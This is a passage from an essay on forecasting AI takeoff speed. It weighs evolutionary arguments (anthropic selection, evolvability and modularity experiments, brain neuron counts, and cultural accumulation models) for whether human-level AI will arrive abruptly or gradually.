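A further comment under the post questioned whether evolution had overlooked anything at all. A physicist might take up abstract algebra only when her research requires it, and learn it fast because she already knows a lot of mathematics. It would be odd to say she had overlooked algebra, because she was trying to learn physics. This is a good defence of Christiano's main point. But the physicist also learned algebra quickly because she had unintentionally prepared for it. If culture similarly depended on general skills, AI developers might see a rapid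 rise in it even though they had wanted it from the beginning.

### Would developers leave similar gains untaken?

Wanting a useful system doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice how to build it. Ngo gives the example of neural networks, which much of the AI field dismissed after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's book *Perceptrons* appeared in 1969. He also suspects that people who had never seen culture would not have predicted its huge benefits for chimpanzees. AI developers can study humans for ideas, but we still understand little about how our own intelligence works, so they could easily miss something important.

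Christiano could answer that overlooked ideas rarely cause sharp jumps when found. AI Impacts looked for single advances worth more than about ten years of earlier progress on measures that people cared about, and it verified only around five, along with several other likely cases. Ngo doubts that AI is comparable to those technologies, because in modern AI a training algorithm produces most of the design and people contribute mainly high-level ideas.

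The growth of computing power therefore matters as well as the flow of ideas. If the two can substitute for each other, steady growth in one will smooth over gaps in the other. If they strengthen each other, an idea that arrives late could have a much bigger effect, but only if its benefit grows with computing power. When computing power doubles every year, an idea that always gives a fourfold gain is worth two years of progress whenever it arrives. But an idea that gives a fourfold gain on small machines and a 64-fold gain on large ones would be worth two years if found early and six if found late. Ngo guessed, though he was very uncertain, that ideas and computing power were increasingly strengthening each other in AI, since researchers increasingly use ideas to exploit computing power instead of replacing it.

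Another consequence is that developers don't know in detail how their systems work, so they can more easily miss a change that would help a lot. They may also fail to specify the abilities they want. They might train an AI on whatever is easiest to measure and hope that broader abilities follow, which is roughly how OpenAI produced GPT-3, a language model trained to predict text. AI development would then resemble evolution more than Christiano allows, because the abilities people care about would again be side effects of a search for something else. Ngo calls this capabilities misspecification. He accepts that it had not yet caused trouble for the field as a whole, but expects it to become more serious as systems grow more sophisticated.

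Ngo also gives a reason to expect smoother progress in AI than in evolution. People can work alongside an AI and do whatever it can't, so a system with large gaps in its abilities can still be worth a lot. An animal has to manage by itself, so a chimpanzee with excellent language but poor climbing would probably starve. This supports Christiano's view of economic usefulness more than it supports any claim about what AI systems can do on their own, because a missing ability would still hold those systems back until someone supplied it.

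### Would any observers see the same history?

Phil Goetz, a commenter on the 2008 debate, raised the possibility against Yudkowsky that conditions favoured intelligence only briefly. He argued that the rapid rise from chimpanzee-like ancestors supports a forecast only if evolution reliably produces ever more intelligent creatures. If favourable conditions are rare, only the few species that benefit from them will ever look back and wonder about their rapid rise.

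Suppose that each period of a million years has an independent 10% chance of favouring intelligence, and that a species needs three such periods in a row to reach human level. Only one in a thousand three-million-year stretches would meet that condition, yet every species that reached human level would find that its own past ended in one. *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, by the philosopher Teruji Thomas, quotes a similar example about asteroids. If humans could evolve only after 10 million years without impacts, then human observers will find an impact-free 10 million years behind them, whatever the true rate of impacts. But Thomas argues that effects of this kind are essentially irrelevant to estimating risks, so their importance is in dispute.

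Michael Vassar, another commenter, replied to Goetz that a selection effect should by default speed up our whole history, not only the last stretch. The lockpicker comparison follows the same logic, since the few who finish in time spend about equally long on every very hard lock. Suppose life had to get through five extremely unlikely steps within 4 billion years. On the planets where it succeeded, each step would have taken about 670 million years on average. The chance that a particular step took under 3 million years would be roughly 1 in 270, which supports Yudkowsky's view that the growth of the human brain was not one of these steps.

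This doesn't quite rule out Goetz's scenario, because the right conditions may take a very long time to arrive and a species may then change quickly. Vassar's rule applies to the wait for those conditions. In our case, the unlikely event could have been some change in climate, diet or social life a few million years ago, after animals had existed for hundreds of millions of years, and the brain would then have grown rapidly as a result. Goetz may still be right that the pressure behind this growth was a fluke, even though Vassar is right that the growth itself need not have been one.

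Goetz's version weakens Yudkowsky's argument only somewhat. If conditions favoured intelligence only for a while, we shouldn't expect other lineages to be on their way to human level. But our ancestors' brains did keep improving during that period, and Yudkowsky's argument mainly requires that later improvements didn't become drastically harder. The argument would be weaker if the improvements themselves were a matter of luck, a possibility that Shulman and Bostrom consider. In one of their scenarios, a smooth path of small improvements leads from simple nervous systems to human minds, and intelligence evolves on most planets with life. In the other, there is no such path, and intelligence evolves on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life. In both scenarios, every civilisation finds that evolution produced its ancestors, so we can't tell from our existence alone which is true.

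Part of the answer depends on how we should reason from the fact that we exist, which philosophers haven't settled. Imagine a universe with a million living planets, where intelligence arises either on 100,000 of them or on just one. Under the self-indication assumption, we favour hypotheses in proportion to how many observers like us they predict. This multiplies the odds that intelligence evolves easily by 100,000 before we look at any fossils, which some people find hard to accept. Under the self-sampling assumption, we reason as if we were a random member of the observers who actually exist. Every observer in either universe finds that intelligence evolved in its past, so finding this in ours doesn't change the odds, and we have to rely on evidence from biology. Using this approach, Shulman and Bostrom found that the evidence rules out many particular versions of the hypothesis that intelligence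 is extremely hard to evolve, but not the hypothesis itself. They concluded that evolution should still make us somewhat more confident that human-level AI is feasible.

Other intelligent animals are useful evidence because our existence didn't depend on them. Octopuses, crows and elephants share a flatworm-like ancestor with us, and each lineage evolved intelligence separately. Shulman lists three possible interpretations in a set of slides. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily from such an ancestor, the step from crow or chimpanzee intelligence to human intelligence may be very hard, or the ancestor's brain may have been unusually easy to extend, which would explain why observers like us evolved from it.

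A very hard last step to human intelligence would weaken Yudkowsky's argument most, because that step falls in the period from which he infers steady returns. Vassar's rule counts against such a step, unless the difficulty lay in waiting for the right conditions. An ancestral brain that was unusually easy to extend would fit both the existence of clever animals and the steady growth of human skulls. In that case, our ancestors progressed partly because they were lucky to inherit such a brain, and AI developers would have the same advantage only if their designs happened to be as easy to extend.

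## Did evolution become better at finding improvements?

Earlier evolution can organise the genes that build a brain in a way that makes the brain easy to extend. Biologists call a lineage's capacity to produce useful heritable variation its evolvability. If our ancestors' evolvability rose over time, later improvements to their brains could have arrived as quickly as earlier ones even if they were harder to find.

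Evolvability can rise without any change in selection. In the earlier example of the breeders' equation, parents 10 points above average raised the next generation by 4 points because 40% of the variation was heritable. If a change in how bodies develop raised that share to 60%, the same selection would raise the next generation by 6 points.

Over longer periods, progress also depends on how many new mutations are useful. An antelope might run faster if all four legs were slightly longer, but limp if only some of them were. If a separate gene controls each leg, and the right mutation in each gene occurs in one birth in 100,000, all four occur together in one birth in 10²⁰. A population with 10,000 births per generation would wait about 10¹⁶ generations for that. If one gene with the same mutation rate controls all four legs, the right mutation occurs about once every ten generations. Selection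 for speed is equally strong in both cases. The example exaggerates the difference, since real populations can often reach the same result through smaller changes, but which traits each gene controls clearly affects how often useful mutations occur.

### Recombination and genetic switches

Sexual reproduction is the standard example of an improved search, since one descendant can inherit helpful mutations that arose in different families. Evolution can also recombine larger pieces called modules, which are groups of parts with many connections to one another and few to anything else. According to *The Emergence of Modularity in Biological Systems* (2012), many proteins consist of almost independent modules, and evolution has joined the DNA that encodes them in new arrangements. A module that binds a certain molecule will often still bind it as part of a different protein.

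Regulatory genes, which turn other genes on or off, allow changes on a larger scale still. Some of them start a whole developmental programme. *Evolution of Modularity* mentions a well-known case in which biologists manipulate specific genes in a fly and its antennae develop as legs. The fly is worse off, but the legs have their parts in the right order because the programme for building a leg already existed. A small change to such a gene can move, repeat or enlarge a structure that works, whereas random changes to each of the genes that build a leg would almost always just damage it.

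A reusable module is therefore roughly what programmers call an abstraction. A programmer can use a routine that sorts a list without knowing how it works, and someone else can improve the routine without rewriting every program that uses it. Likewise, the signal that starts leg development can be simple even though the leg is complicated. Evolution can then change where legs grow without changing how they are built, or the reverse.

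The comparison has limits, because no part of the fly understands what a leg is. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, Yudkowsky makes the related point that selection produces a general solution only if generality is an advantage in the environment. In his parable, creatures evolve the ability to add 5 to a number, then a separate ability to add 6 to odd numbers, and so on. Eventually these special cases cover nearly everything the creatures encounter, and general addition would no longer bring any advantage.

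### Evolving circuits under changing goals

Simulated evolution seldom produces modules by itself. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) explains that non-modular designs vastly outnumber modular ones and usually perform slightly better. Even a population that starts with a modular design soon loses it, because there is nearly always some new connection between the modules that raises fitness.

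In 2005, Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon found an exception. They evolved circuits made of NAND gates, simple components that can be combined to compute any logical function. The task was to take four inputs, x, y, w and z, and compute

(x XOR y) AND (w XOR z)

where XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. Under this fixed goal, evolution typically produced a compact tangle, in one case of 10 gates. Kashtan and Alon then changed the goal every 20 generations, replacing the AND in the middle with an OR and later changing it back. Now the circuits typically evolved three modules. Two computed the XORs, and the third combined their results. One such circuit used 11 gates, so it was slightly larger than the tangle, but rewiring a few connections was enough to adapt it to each new goal.

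The changing goals also made evolution faster. In *Varying environments can speed up evolution*, Kashtan, Noor and Alon (2007) counted the generations that an initially random population needed to solve a problem perfectly. On the hardest circuit problems, populations whose goals changed in this modular way succeeded 95 ± 45 times faster than populations with a fixed goal. Three other ways of varying the goal gave speed-ups of 45 ± 20, 2.5 ± 2 and less than 1, meaning slower than with a fixed goal. Modular change gave the largest speed-up, though the margins of error of the top two results overlap.

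Changing goals sped up evolution more on harder problems. The speed-up grew roughly as the 0.7th power of the time evolution took under a fixed goal. If one problem takes 100 times as long as another under fixed goals, its speed-up is about 25 times as large (100^0.7), so it takes only about 4 times as long under changing goals. Someone who watched only evolution under changing goals could seriously underestimate how much harder the problem was.

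The 2009 model illustrates why this happens. In its smallest version, evolution adjusts two numbers, a and b, that determine how an output depends on two inputs. One goal requires a + b = 1, the other requires a − b = 1, and large values of either number slightly reduce fitness. Under the first goal alone, many pairs work. The population quickly finds one, then moves slowly towards the best, a = b = ½, because the pairs differ only slightly in fitness. If the goals alternate, only a = 1, b = 0 satisfies both. This solution is modular because the output depends on only one input. Each change of goal also returns the population to a steep fitness slope, where it evolves faster.

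With a cost weight of 0.01, the slowest part of the search takes about 50 units of time under the fixed goal and about half a unit when the goals alternate rapidly. This hundredfold difference is close to the largest speed-up in the circuits. In this small model, however, the population also satisfies the fixed goal quickly, and the time saved by alternating goals would otherwise be spent on refinement.

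It is uncertain how often such conditions occur in nature. In *Computer simulation shows how evolution may have speeded up* (2007), Kashtan suggests that every new environment presents a slightly different combination of the subgoals of eating, avoiding predators and reproducing. But *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills* notes that changing goals produce modularity only at certain rates of change, that the effect can fail to appear in other types of network, and that it is unclear how many natural environments change modularly. More recently, *The variability of evolvability* compared changing and static environments in 105 experimental set-ups and found that changing environments had mixed effects on the fitness populations reached.

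There is some evidence from living things. *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* reports that bacteria from changing environments tend to have more modular metabolic networks than those from stable ones. But it also proposes that modules can evolve even if the environment never changes, because genes that have to behave differently in different parts of a body may separate into modules so that a change in one part doesn't cause trouble in another. *Adaptation is influenced by the complexity of environmental change during evolution* reports laboratory experiments in which microbes alternated between two growth conditions, one of which included a drug. The rate of switching affected how fast they adapted, and random switching tended to favour generalists. So a changing environment can alter the speed of evolution, but it doesn't reliably increase it.

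### Producing forms that selection never favoured

Fast adaptation to *new* goals is better evidence that a population has become good at searching than fast adaptation to old goals, which may only mean that it has kept the old solutions. In *Facilitated Variation*, Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2008) simulated the evolution of logic circuits and RNA molecules under changing goals. Both then adapted rapidly to new combinations of the same subgoals.

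*How evolution learns to generalise* (Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues, 2017) then looked for the conditions that make this possible. The researchers simulated a network of genes that influence one another's activity as an embryo develops. The adult is a pattern, drawn as an insect with four features, such as front wings and a tail, that are each present or absent. Half of the sixteen possible insects are exact opposites of the other half, so the team set them aside and kept a family of eight.

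Selection favoured only three of the eight, one at a time. Afterwards, the researchers fed the evolved network random starting values and recorded which insects developed.

| Condition during evolution | Insects the network tended to produce |
|---|---|
| Target changes every 2 generations | one compromise that had never been a target |
| Target changes every 4 million generations | only the first target |
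| Target changes every 40,000 generations | the three targets and, less often, three new members of the family |
| Every 20,000 generations, with random noise in the target | new members somewhat more often |
| Every 20,000 generations, with a cost that falls mainly on strong connections | new members somewhat more often |
| Every 20,000 generations, with a cost on every connection | all eight members of the family |

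No rate of change was enough for the network to produce the whole family. When the target changed every 20,000 generations and there was no other pressure, the network at first became better at producing both the past targets and the rest of the family. Later it kept improving at the past targets but became worse at the rest. Machine-learning researchers call this over-fitting, where a system memorises accidental details of its examples and so performs worse on new cases.

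A penalty on every connection prevented this. If two features happen to appear together in a few past targets, a network can evolve a connection between them, but the benefit is too small to outweigh the penalty, so the connection is lost. Connections between the parts of a wing are useful for every target, so they survive. This leaves four modules that can vary independently, and random changes now alter whole features instead of scrambling them. The network began with 16 traits that could each take two values, which allowed 65,536 patterns, and ended with four modules that could each take two forms, which allowed 16.

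The team also tested how quickly the networks adapted. They froze the evolved connections, let the remaining genes evolve for up to 2,500 generations towards each possible target, and repeated this 1,000 times. The sparse networks adapted significantly faster than those that had evolved under changing targets alone.

These conditions were favourable, however. Kouvaris and colleagues built all eight insects from the same four features, so there was a simple regularity to discover. They also had to tune the cost. A range of values worked, but when the cost was somewhat higher, the network learned nothing useful about its targets. Nobody knows whether the genes that build a primate brain have been subject to a comparable cost, or whether the problems our ancestors solved had a similarly simple structure.

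### Can evolution prepare for the future?

One objection, which Yudkowsky also raised, is that selection cannot favour a trait because it will be useful later. Selection may even reduce evolvability. Kouvaris and colleagues note that when selection can act on how much offspring vary, it nearly always reduces the variation, since most departures from a successful design are harmful.

The reply is that past selection can shape the variation a lineage produces, and this variation may happen to suit the future. Richard Watson, one of Kouvaris's co-authors, and Eörs Szathmáry argued this in *How can evolution learn?* (2016). A person who has learned to read from a few hundred books can read a new one without having foreseen it, because the new book uses the same letters. Kouvaris and colleagues show that natural selection can produce such variation without foresight. In their simulation, a mutation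 spreads only if it immediately raises fitness under the current target, and there is only one lineage, so more evolvable lineages cannot win by outlasting others.

Evolvability can also be a by-product of selection for an immediate benefit. *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (Clune, Mouret and Lipson, 2013) describes computer experiments that selected networks for performance and low connection costs, but not for evolvability. These networks became significantly more modular and more evolvable than networks selected for performance alone. Nerve fibres take up space and use energy, so a similar pressure on brains is plausible. Recombination may have an immediate benefit too. A commenter on *Life's Story Continues*, who wrote that long-term benefits are often "short term benefits writ large", argued that variation among offspring helps them escape parasites that have adapted to their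 parents.

Selection is sometimes too weak to remove a trait before it becomes useful. *Fruit of Preterition*, an essay on natural selection and AI, explains that selection can reliably act on an advantage or disadvantage s in a population of N only if s × N is at least about 1. In a population of 10,000, it cannot reliably remove a trait with a disadvantage below 0.01%. A spare copy of a gene may have a smaller disadvantage than that, so it can persist by luck until a mutation gives it a new use.

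The same essay gives a rough condition under which selection could favour a trait that slightly harms individuals but helps the population adapt. The harm must be too small for selection to act on, while the benefit to the group must be large enough. With a harm of 0.005% and a benefit of 1%, this is possible in populations of 100 to 20,000. The essay calls the derivation "very heuristic" and says spectacular examples seem uncommon in biology.

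This shows that evolvability can improve, but not how much it did. Past selection prepares a lineage for new problems only to the extent that they resemble old ones. Early experience with hunting and toolmaking might have organised ancestral brains so that mathematics was later easy to learn, or it might have produced brains more like those of the creatures that could add 5 but not 7.

### Did the search improve within the human lineage?

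The clearest gains in evolution's ability to find improvements are far older than the human lineage. Flies and humans both reproduce sexually and use regulatory genes to switch on developmental programmes. Chimpanzees inherited these traits too, so the traits alone cannot explain why humans developed science and chimpanzees did not.

Their age also limits their effect on Yudkowsky's argument. In 2013 he compared the stretch from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* with the stretch from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens*, which together cover only the last five million years. A search method that was already in place would have sped up both stretches, so it doesn't affect the comparison. Only an improvement in the search method during those five million years could have hidden a fall in returns.

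There is no good evidence that evolution became better at finding improvements in our ancestors. The experiments used logic circuits, RNA and simplified gene networks, so they show only that such gains are possible. Püschel and colleagues found that brain size increased faster within more recent species, but either rising evolvability or stronger selection could produce that trend. To show that evolvability rose, researchers would need evidence that the *same* selection produced a larger or more useful response in later ancestors than in earlier ones, which skulls alone can't provide.

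Some changes may even have slowed evolution's search for improvements. If later species took longer to mature, they had fewer generations per million years. Small or divided populations would also have lost many slight improvements to chance.

The genes that affect brain growth could still have become better organised over the last few million years without leaving any trace in fossils. If the genetic links between traits that drove brain growth in González-Forero's model also exist in reality, and if they changed, the same selection could have started to produce larger brains more easily. This possibility is a reason to be less confident in inferring steady returns from steady growth, but we have no basis for saying how much less.

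### The watchmaker and the stock of parts

Evolution could also have made rapid progress late on without getting better at searching, because it had more existing parts to build on. Such parts bring complicated designs within a few small changes of the current one.

Herbert Simon, an economist and pioneer of AI, illustrated the value of building things from stable parts in 1962 with two imaginary watchmakers, Hora and Tempus. Both make the same watch, which has 1,000 pieces. Customers keep telephoning, and whenever a watchmaker puts down an unfinished assembly to answer, it falls apart. Tempus builds each watch in one go, so when he is interrupted he loses all his work on that watch. Hora first makes 100 stable units of ten pieces, joins these into 10 larger units, and joins those into a watch. She completes 111 assemblies instead of one, but she loses only a few steps when she is interrupted.

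Let p be the chance of an interruption at each step. The expected number of steps needed to finish an assembly of n pieces is

(1/(1 − p)ⁿ − 1) / p

With p = 1%, Hora needs an average of about 10.6 steps for each assembly of ten, or 1,174 for the whole watch. Tempus has about a 0.004% chance of adding 1,000 pieces in a row without interruption, so he needs an average of 2.3 million steps.

| Chance of interruption per step | Steps for Tempus | Steps for Hora | Hora's advantage |
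|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,720 | 1,116 | 1.5 times |
| 1% | 2.3 million | 1,174 | about 2,000 times |
| 2% | 30 billion | 1,243 | about 24 million times |

The advantage therefore depends heavily on how fragile unfinished work is. Evolution is not quite like either watchmaker, because genomes don't fall apart when a mutation fails. In evolution, an interruption corresponds to losing a half-built combination that doesn't yet help its bearer, and a stable unit corresponds to a part that is already useful.

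*The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski et al., 2003) showed the importance of useful intermediate stages in experiments with digital organisms, small computer programs that copy themselves with occasional errors and compete for computing time. Programs could earn more time by performing logical functions. A complex function evolved only when the researchers also rewarded simpler ones, which supplied pieces that later programs could reuse. *Guided evolution of in silico microbial populations in complex environments* (Mozhayskiy and Tagkopoulos, 2012) reported a related result, that simulated microbes evolved faster when they passed through a series of increasingly complex environments. In both studies the researchers chose the intermediate stages, whereas in nature such stages are available only where the simpler versions happen to be useful.

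The watchmakers also show how misleading the last stage can be. Hora's watch has 1,000 pieces, just like the one Tempus struggles to finish, but joining her ten large units into a watch takes her only about 10.6 steps, less than 1% of her work. A visitor who saw only this stage might conclude that a watch is a simple device with ten parts.

### Old parts in human brains

Many biological parts are useful far beyond their original purpose. Yudkowsky's example in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* is the ribosome, the machine that builds proteins in a cell by reading genetic instructions. It can make a far wider range of proteins than it made when it evolved. Once cells had ribosomes, a change to a gene could produce a new protein without a new machine to build it.

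He thinks neurons probably contain something similar, a learning rule that works on many kinds of problem. In Hebbian learning, for example, connections grow stronger between neurons that are active together. This rule works the same whether the activity comes from the eyes, the ears or the hands, so a brain that acquires a new source of information doesn't need a new learning rule. If animals with complex brains share rules of this kind, the rules existed long before humans did.

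Such parts can also make evolution accelerate. Ten parts can form 45 pairs, and twenty can form 190. Yudkowsky points out in *Life's Story Continues* that evolution can speed up exponentially with the same search process if having more genes brings more opportunities to improve them. But the share of combinations that are useful might fall as the number of parts grows, so we can't conclude from the number of pairs alone that progress will accelerate.

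Gene duplication is the best example of reuse within the human lineage. When a cell accidentally copies a gene, the original can keep its old function while the copy changes. The *NOTCH2NL* genes arose from partial copies of *NOTCH2*, a much older gene involved in signaling between cells. Working versions appear to exist only in the human lineage. In laboratory studies, they delay when stem cells in the developing brain turn into neurons. This keeps more stem cells dividing, which can eventually produce more neurons.

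A change of this kind can have a large and coherent effect because the programme for building a brain already exists, so evolution can enlarge the brain without a new design. If every stem cell doubled in each round of division, one extra round would double the final number of neurons, and 1.6 extra rounds would triple it. Human brains are about three times the size of chimpanzee brains. Real development is much less uniform, and *NOTCH2NL* is only one of many genetic differences between the two species, so we can't attribute the whole gap to it.

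This case does not show that evolution had become better at searching, because duplication is an ancient kind of mutation and this one may just have been lucky. The number of neurons also doesn't determine what a brain can do with them. The case is consistent with the last stretch of human evolution being short because nearly all the necessary parts were already there.

### What AI developers would need to start with

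If evolution became better at finding improvements, that weakens some versions of the argument for fast takeoff more than others. The comparison within the last five million years is fairly safe unless evidence turns up that evolution's search improved recently. Yudkowsky's longer comparison, between the hundreds of millions of years before *Homo erectus* and the time from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens*, is more vulnerable because evolution may well have become better at searching over such a long period.

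By a rough calculation, a moderate gain in evolution's search efficiency lengthens the forecast for the last stage a lot but still leaves it short. Suppose the first stage took 500 million years and the second 2 million. If evolution searched equally well in both, the second stage needed 0.4% as much searching as the first, and engineers who spent eighty years on the first would need about four months for the second. If evolution searched ten times better in the second stage, the figure rises to 4%, or just over three years. Evolution would have had to search about 280 times better for the second stage to take engineers the ninety years that would astonish Yudkowsky.

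Developers might also be able to copy what made evolution more efficient. Evolution's goals changed by accident, but developers can choose training tasks that share subproblems. Nick Cheney, a computer scientist at the University of Vermont, sees a parallel between evolution in variable environments and online continual learning, which is AI research on systems that keep learning as their tasks change. If such methods make AI easier to improve, an evolutionary record that depended on rising evolvability would be less of a warning.

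All of these calculations also assume that engineers who match an ancestor's performance have built the same parts that ancestor had. Suppose a human mind needs 100 parts and our last common ancestor with chimpanzees had 98 of them, so evolution had to add only two. If engineers have built the same 98 and add one part per year, they are two years from human level. But if they matched the ancestor on most tests by other means, with only 60 of the parts, they could be 40 years away. Yudkowsky allowed for something like this when he imagined engineers matching *Homo erectus* with a design nothing like its brain.

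The last steps to human-level AI could be shorter or longer than the last steps in human evolution. Artificial neural networks already have general learning rules, which are among the most widely reusable parts a mind can have. They may also have parts that our ancestors lacked, and engineers can copy a successful component into a new system without waiting for it to spread through a population. The remaining steps could be even shorter than ours if AI already has the parts that evolved slowly and with difficulty, and lacks only a few that connect them. But if AI lacks something that every ape has and that took animals hundreds of millions of years to evolve, we can't use the short distance between apes and humans to estimate how far AI has to go. Nobody has a list of the parts of a human mind, so developers can't count how many of them AI already has.

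## Did humans pull ahead through better brains or through culture?

The human mind seems to have evolved gradually from an ape's, at least at the coarse resolution of the fossil record. The rise in human power that followed was much more abrupt. One explanation is that our ancestors crossed a cognitive threshold, a level of ability at which a mind can suddenly solve a far wider range of problems. Another is that they became able to retain what they learned, so knowledge built up over generations while individual minds changed little. The difference matters for AI because a developer's next model might cross a cognitive threshold, whereas AI systems already learn from the knowledge that people have built up.

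### A larger brain of the same kind

Yudkowsky and Soares argue for a threshold in intelligence in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They point out that human and chimpanzee brains share much of their anatomy, and that humans have no extra "engineering" module to explain why only they can reach the moon. They allow for some differences in wiring and a more developed prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, but see size as the main difference, since our brains are three or four times as large. Our ancestors' brains improved in small steps, yet an enormous gap in ability opened.

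Like Yudkowsky in 2013, they compare this to a nuclear chain reaction. With a little more uranium, each neutron produces more than one new neutron on average, and the reaction keeps growing instead of dying out, although the neutrons are the same as before.

Counts of brain cells support the idea that the human brain is built like other primate brains. In *The Human Brain in Numbers*, Suzana Herculano-Houzel (2009) reviewed results from a method that counts cells by breaking brain tissue down into an even suspension. She found that the human brain has about as many neurons as expected for a primate brain of its size. The cerebral cortex makes up 82% of the brain's mass but has only 19% of its neurons, a share similar to that in other mammals.

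This finding concerns the number of neurons in a brain of a given size, so it is compatible with the earlier result that our brains are exceptionally large for a primate of our size. Herculano-Houzel also questions that earlier result. In her sample of primates, the human brain is within 10% of the size that our body mass predicts, and she suggests that the great apes are the outliers because their bodies are so large.

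Primates also fit more neurons into a given volume than many other mammals do. A capuchin monkey's brain weighs 52 g and a capybara's 75 g, but the capuchin's behaviour is far more flexible. The total number of neurons isn't a reliable guide to ability, though. In *The elephant brain in numbers*, Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014) counted 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, about three times the human average. Of these, 97.5% were in the cerebellum, which helps coordinate movement, and only about 6 billion were elsewhere.

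Humans do have the most cortical neurons. Labroots (2016) quotes Herculano-Houzel's figures of 16 billion for humans, 9 billion for gorillas and orangutans, and 6 to 7 billion for chimpanzees. That is only about two and a half times as many for a human as for a chimpanzee. But researchers have tried several measures of brains in the hope of explaining why humans are cleverest, so it isn't surprising that one of them ranks humans first.

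### From brain size to computing power

Some forecasters go on to treat a brain as a computer whose power is proportional to its size. On that view, the whole difference between chimpanzees and humans came from a three- to fourfold increase in computing power and some changes to the wiring. AI developers can achieve such an increase quickly. Yudkowsky and Soares note that OpenAI's GPT-2 had about 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), while an unofficial estimate for GPT-4 is 1.8 trillion. That is a roughly thousandfold increase in about four years. At this pace, models triple in size in just over seven months and quadruple in just over nine. If ability grew with size as it supposedly did in primates, AI could go from a chimpanzee's level to ours in less than a year.

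Yudkowsky and Soares don't commit to this. They write that another three- or fourfold increase might be enough, or that AI might need an entirely different architecture and a decade of research.

The same figures also show why size can't be the full explanation. A thousandfold increase contains more than six triplings, and they did not each bring an advance like the one from chimpanzees to humans. If tripling ever has such an effect, it does so only near particular thresholds, and comparing humans with chimpanzees doesn't show where those thresholds are.

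The computation needed for learning can also grow faster than size. Developers usually increase the training text in proportion to a model's size, so a model three times as large takes about nine times as much computation to train. Humans have both larger brains and longer childhoods than chimpanzees, so adults of the two species differ more in total learning than in brain size.

The neuron counts are also uncertain. *Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2024) challenged the usual figure for the whole human brain and gave a range of 61 to 99 billion. *The uniqueness of the human brain* cites three studies in which the number of cortical neurons varied by 100% or more between people, which is a bigger problem for the argument. Some of that variation may be measurement error. But if one healthy adult can have twice as many cortical neurons as another, and the gap in ability between them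 is still much smaller than the gap between humans and chimpanzees, then humans having two and a half times as many as chimpanzees doesn't explain much by itself. Someone who believes in a threshold could answer that both adults are already above it.

It is also unclear how much of the wiring changed. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* reports that the prefrontal cortex makes up nearly 30% of the human neocortex and 17% of the chimpanzee's. Herculano-Houzel writes that modern measurements have overturned the idea that this region is relatively enlarged in humans, although one part of it, area 10, may have relatively more neurons. If the important changes were in the wiring, a larger AI of the same design might never make a similar leap in intelligence.

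Timing is the biggest problem for an explanation based on brains alone. Neanderthal brains were about as large as ours, and people with modern skeletons existed for well over 100,000 years before anyone farmed. A cognitive threshold might explain why humans could eventually build spacecraft, but something else had to accumulate first.

Yudkowsky and Soares say they don't know what the threshold was. It might have been communication, a grasp of abstract concepts that made communication worthwhile, a mixture of abilities that all had to be good enough at once, or something nobody has thought of. They conclude that nobody can look at a current AI and tell how near it is to a similar threshold. AI systems had some knowledge of language and science from the start, so they may not need to take the steps that mattered most for us. They could instead lack something our ancestors always had, such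 as good long-term memory.

### Henrich's account of culture

In *The Secret of Our Success*, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that humans pulled ahead mainly through accumulated knowledge. Without the know-how they inherit from others, he says, individual people would not be much more intelligent than other apes. On his account, as the stock of tools, recipes and hunting methods grew, the people who were best at learning from others gained an advantage. Selection therefore favoured larger brains and better social learning, which let the stock grow further.

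It is hard to explain how this loop began. A large brain uses a lot of energy, and an animal can gain only so much by working things out for itself. Beyond that point, a larger brain is worth the extra energy only if there is plenty of know-how to learn from others, but that know-how can't build up until brains are already fairly large.

Henrich suggests that our ancestors got past this obstacle after they moved from the trees to the ground. Their hands were free for tools, and they could more easily find tools others had left behind. Predators forced them into larger groups, where there were more people to copy. Large groups also made it worthwhile for some males to form lasting bonds with females, so children grew up among more relatives, who could teach them and help feed them through a long childhood. Henrich considers this part of his story quite speculative. His account would explain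 why other clever animals, such as dolphins, have no civilisation, but an explanation that relies on so many features coming together once is hard to test.

Henrich and the supporters of a threshold agree that brains improved, but they disagree about what the improvement did. Henrich thinks it mainly helped people learn what others knew.

### How retention sets the level of knowledge

A small model shows how much can depend on absorbing knowledge. Suppose that each generation keeps a share r of what the previous one knew and adds one new item of its own:

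knowledge of the next generation = r × present knowledge + 1

As in the earlier farming example, knowledge settles at 1/(1 − r) items. The table also shows how long a group that starts with no knowledge takes to reach half that level.

| Share kept (r) | Stable level of knowledge | Generations needed to get halfway |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 items | 1 |
| 0.9 | 10 items | 7 |
| 0.99 | 100 items | 69 |

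People in the last row know fifty times as much as people in the first, though they are no better at inventing things. Most of the rise comes from the final small improvement in retention. Raising retention from 0.5 to 0.9 multiplies the stock of knowledge by five, and raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies it by ten, because the stock is inversely proportional to the share that each generation loses.

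In this form, however, the model never produces an explosion. The stock grows by at most one item per generation, and with 25-year generations, the group in the last row needs about 1,700 years to get halfway. Human knowledge has grown faster as it accumulated, presumably because old knowledge helps people discover more. We can add this to the model by letting each generation also discover new items equal to 2% of the existing stock.

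| Share kept (r) | Items after 100 generations | Items after 1,000 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 63 | 100 |
| 0.98 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.99 | 170 | about 2.1 million |

After 2,500 years, the three groups still look fairly similar. After 25,000 years, one has stopped at 100 items and another has more than two million. The outcome depends on whether the share kept and the 2% add up to more than one. The same mathematics describes the nuclear reaction, with neutrons in place of items of knowledge.

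The numbers are invented, and real growth would run into limits such as food and population. Still, the model shows that culture can have a threshold of its own. A slight improvement in brains could push a population over it, and the visible results could come hundreds of generations later. This fits the long delay between the first modern skeletons and the start of farming better than a leap in individual ability does.

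### Children, chimpanzees and puzzle boxes

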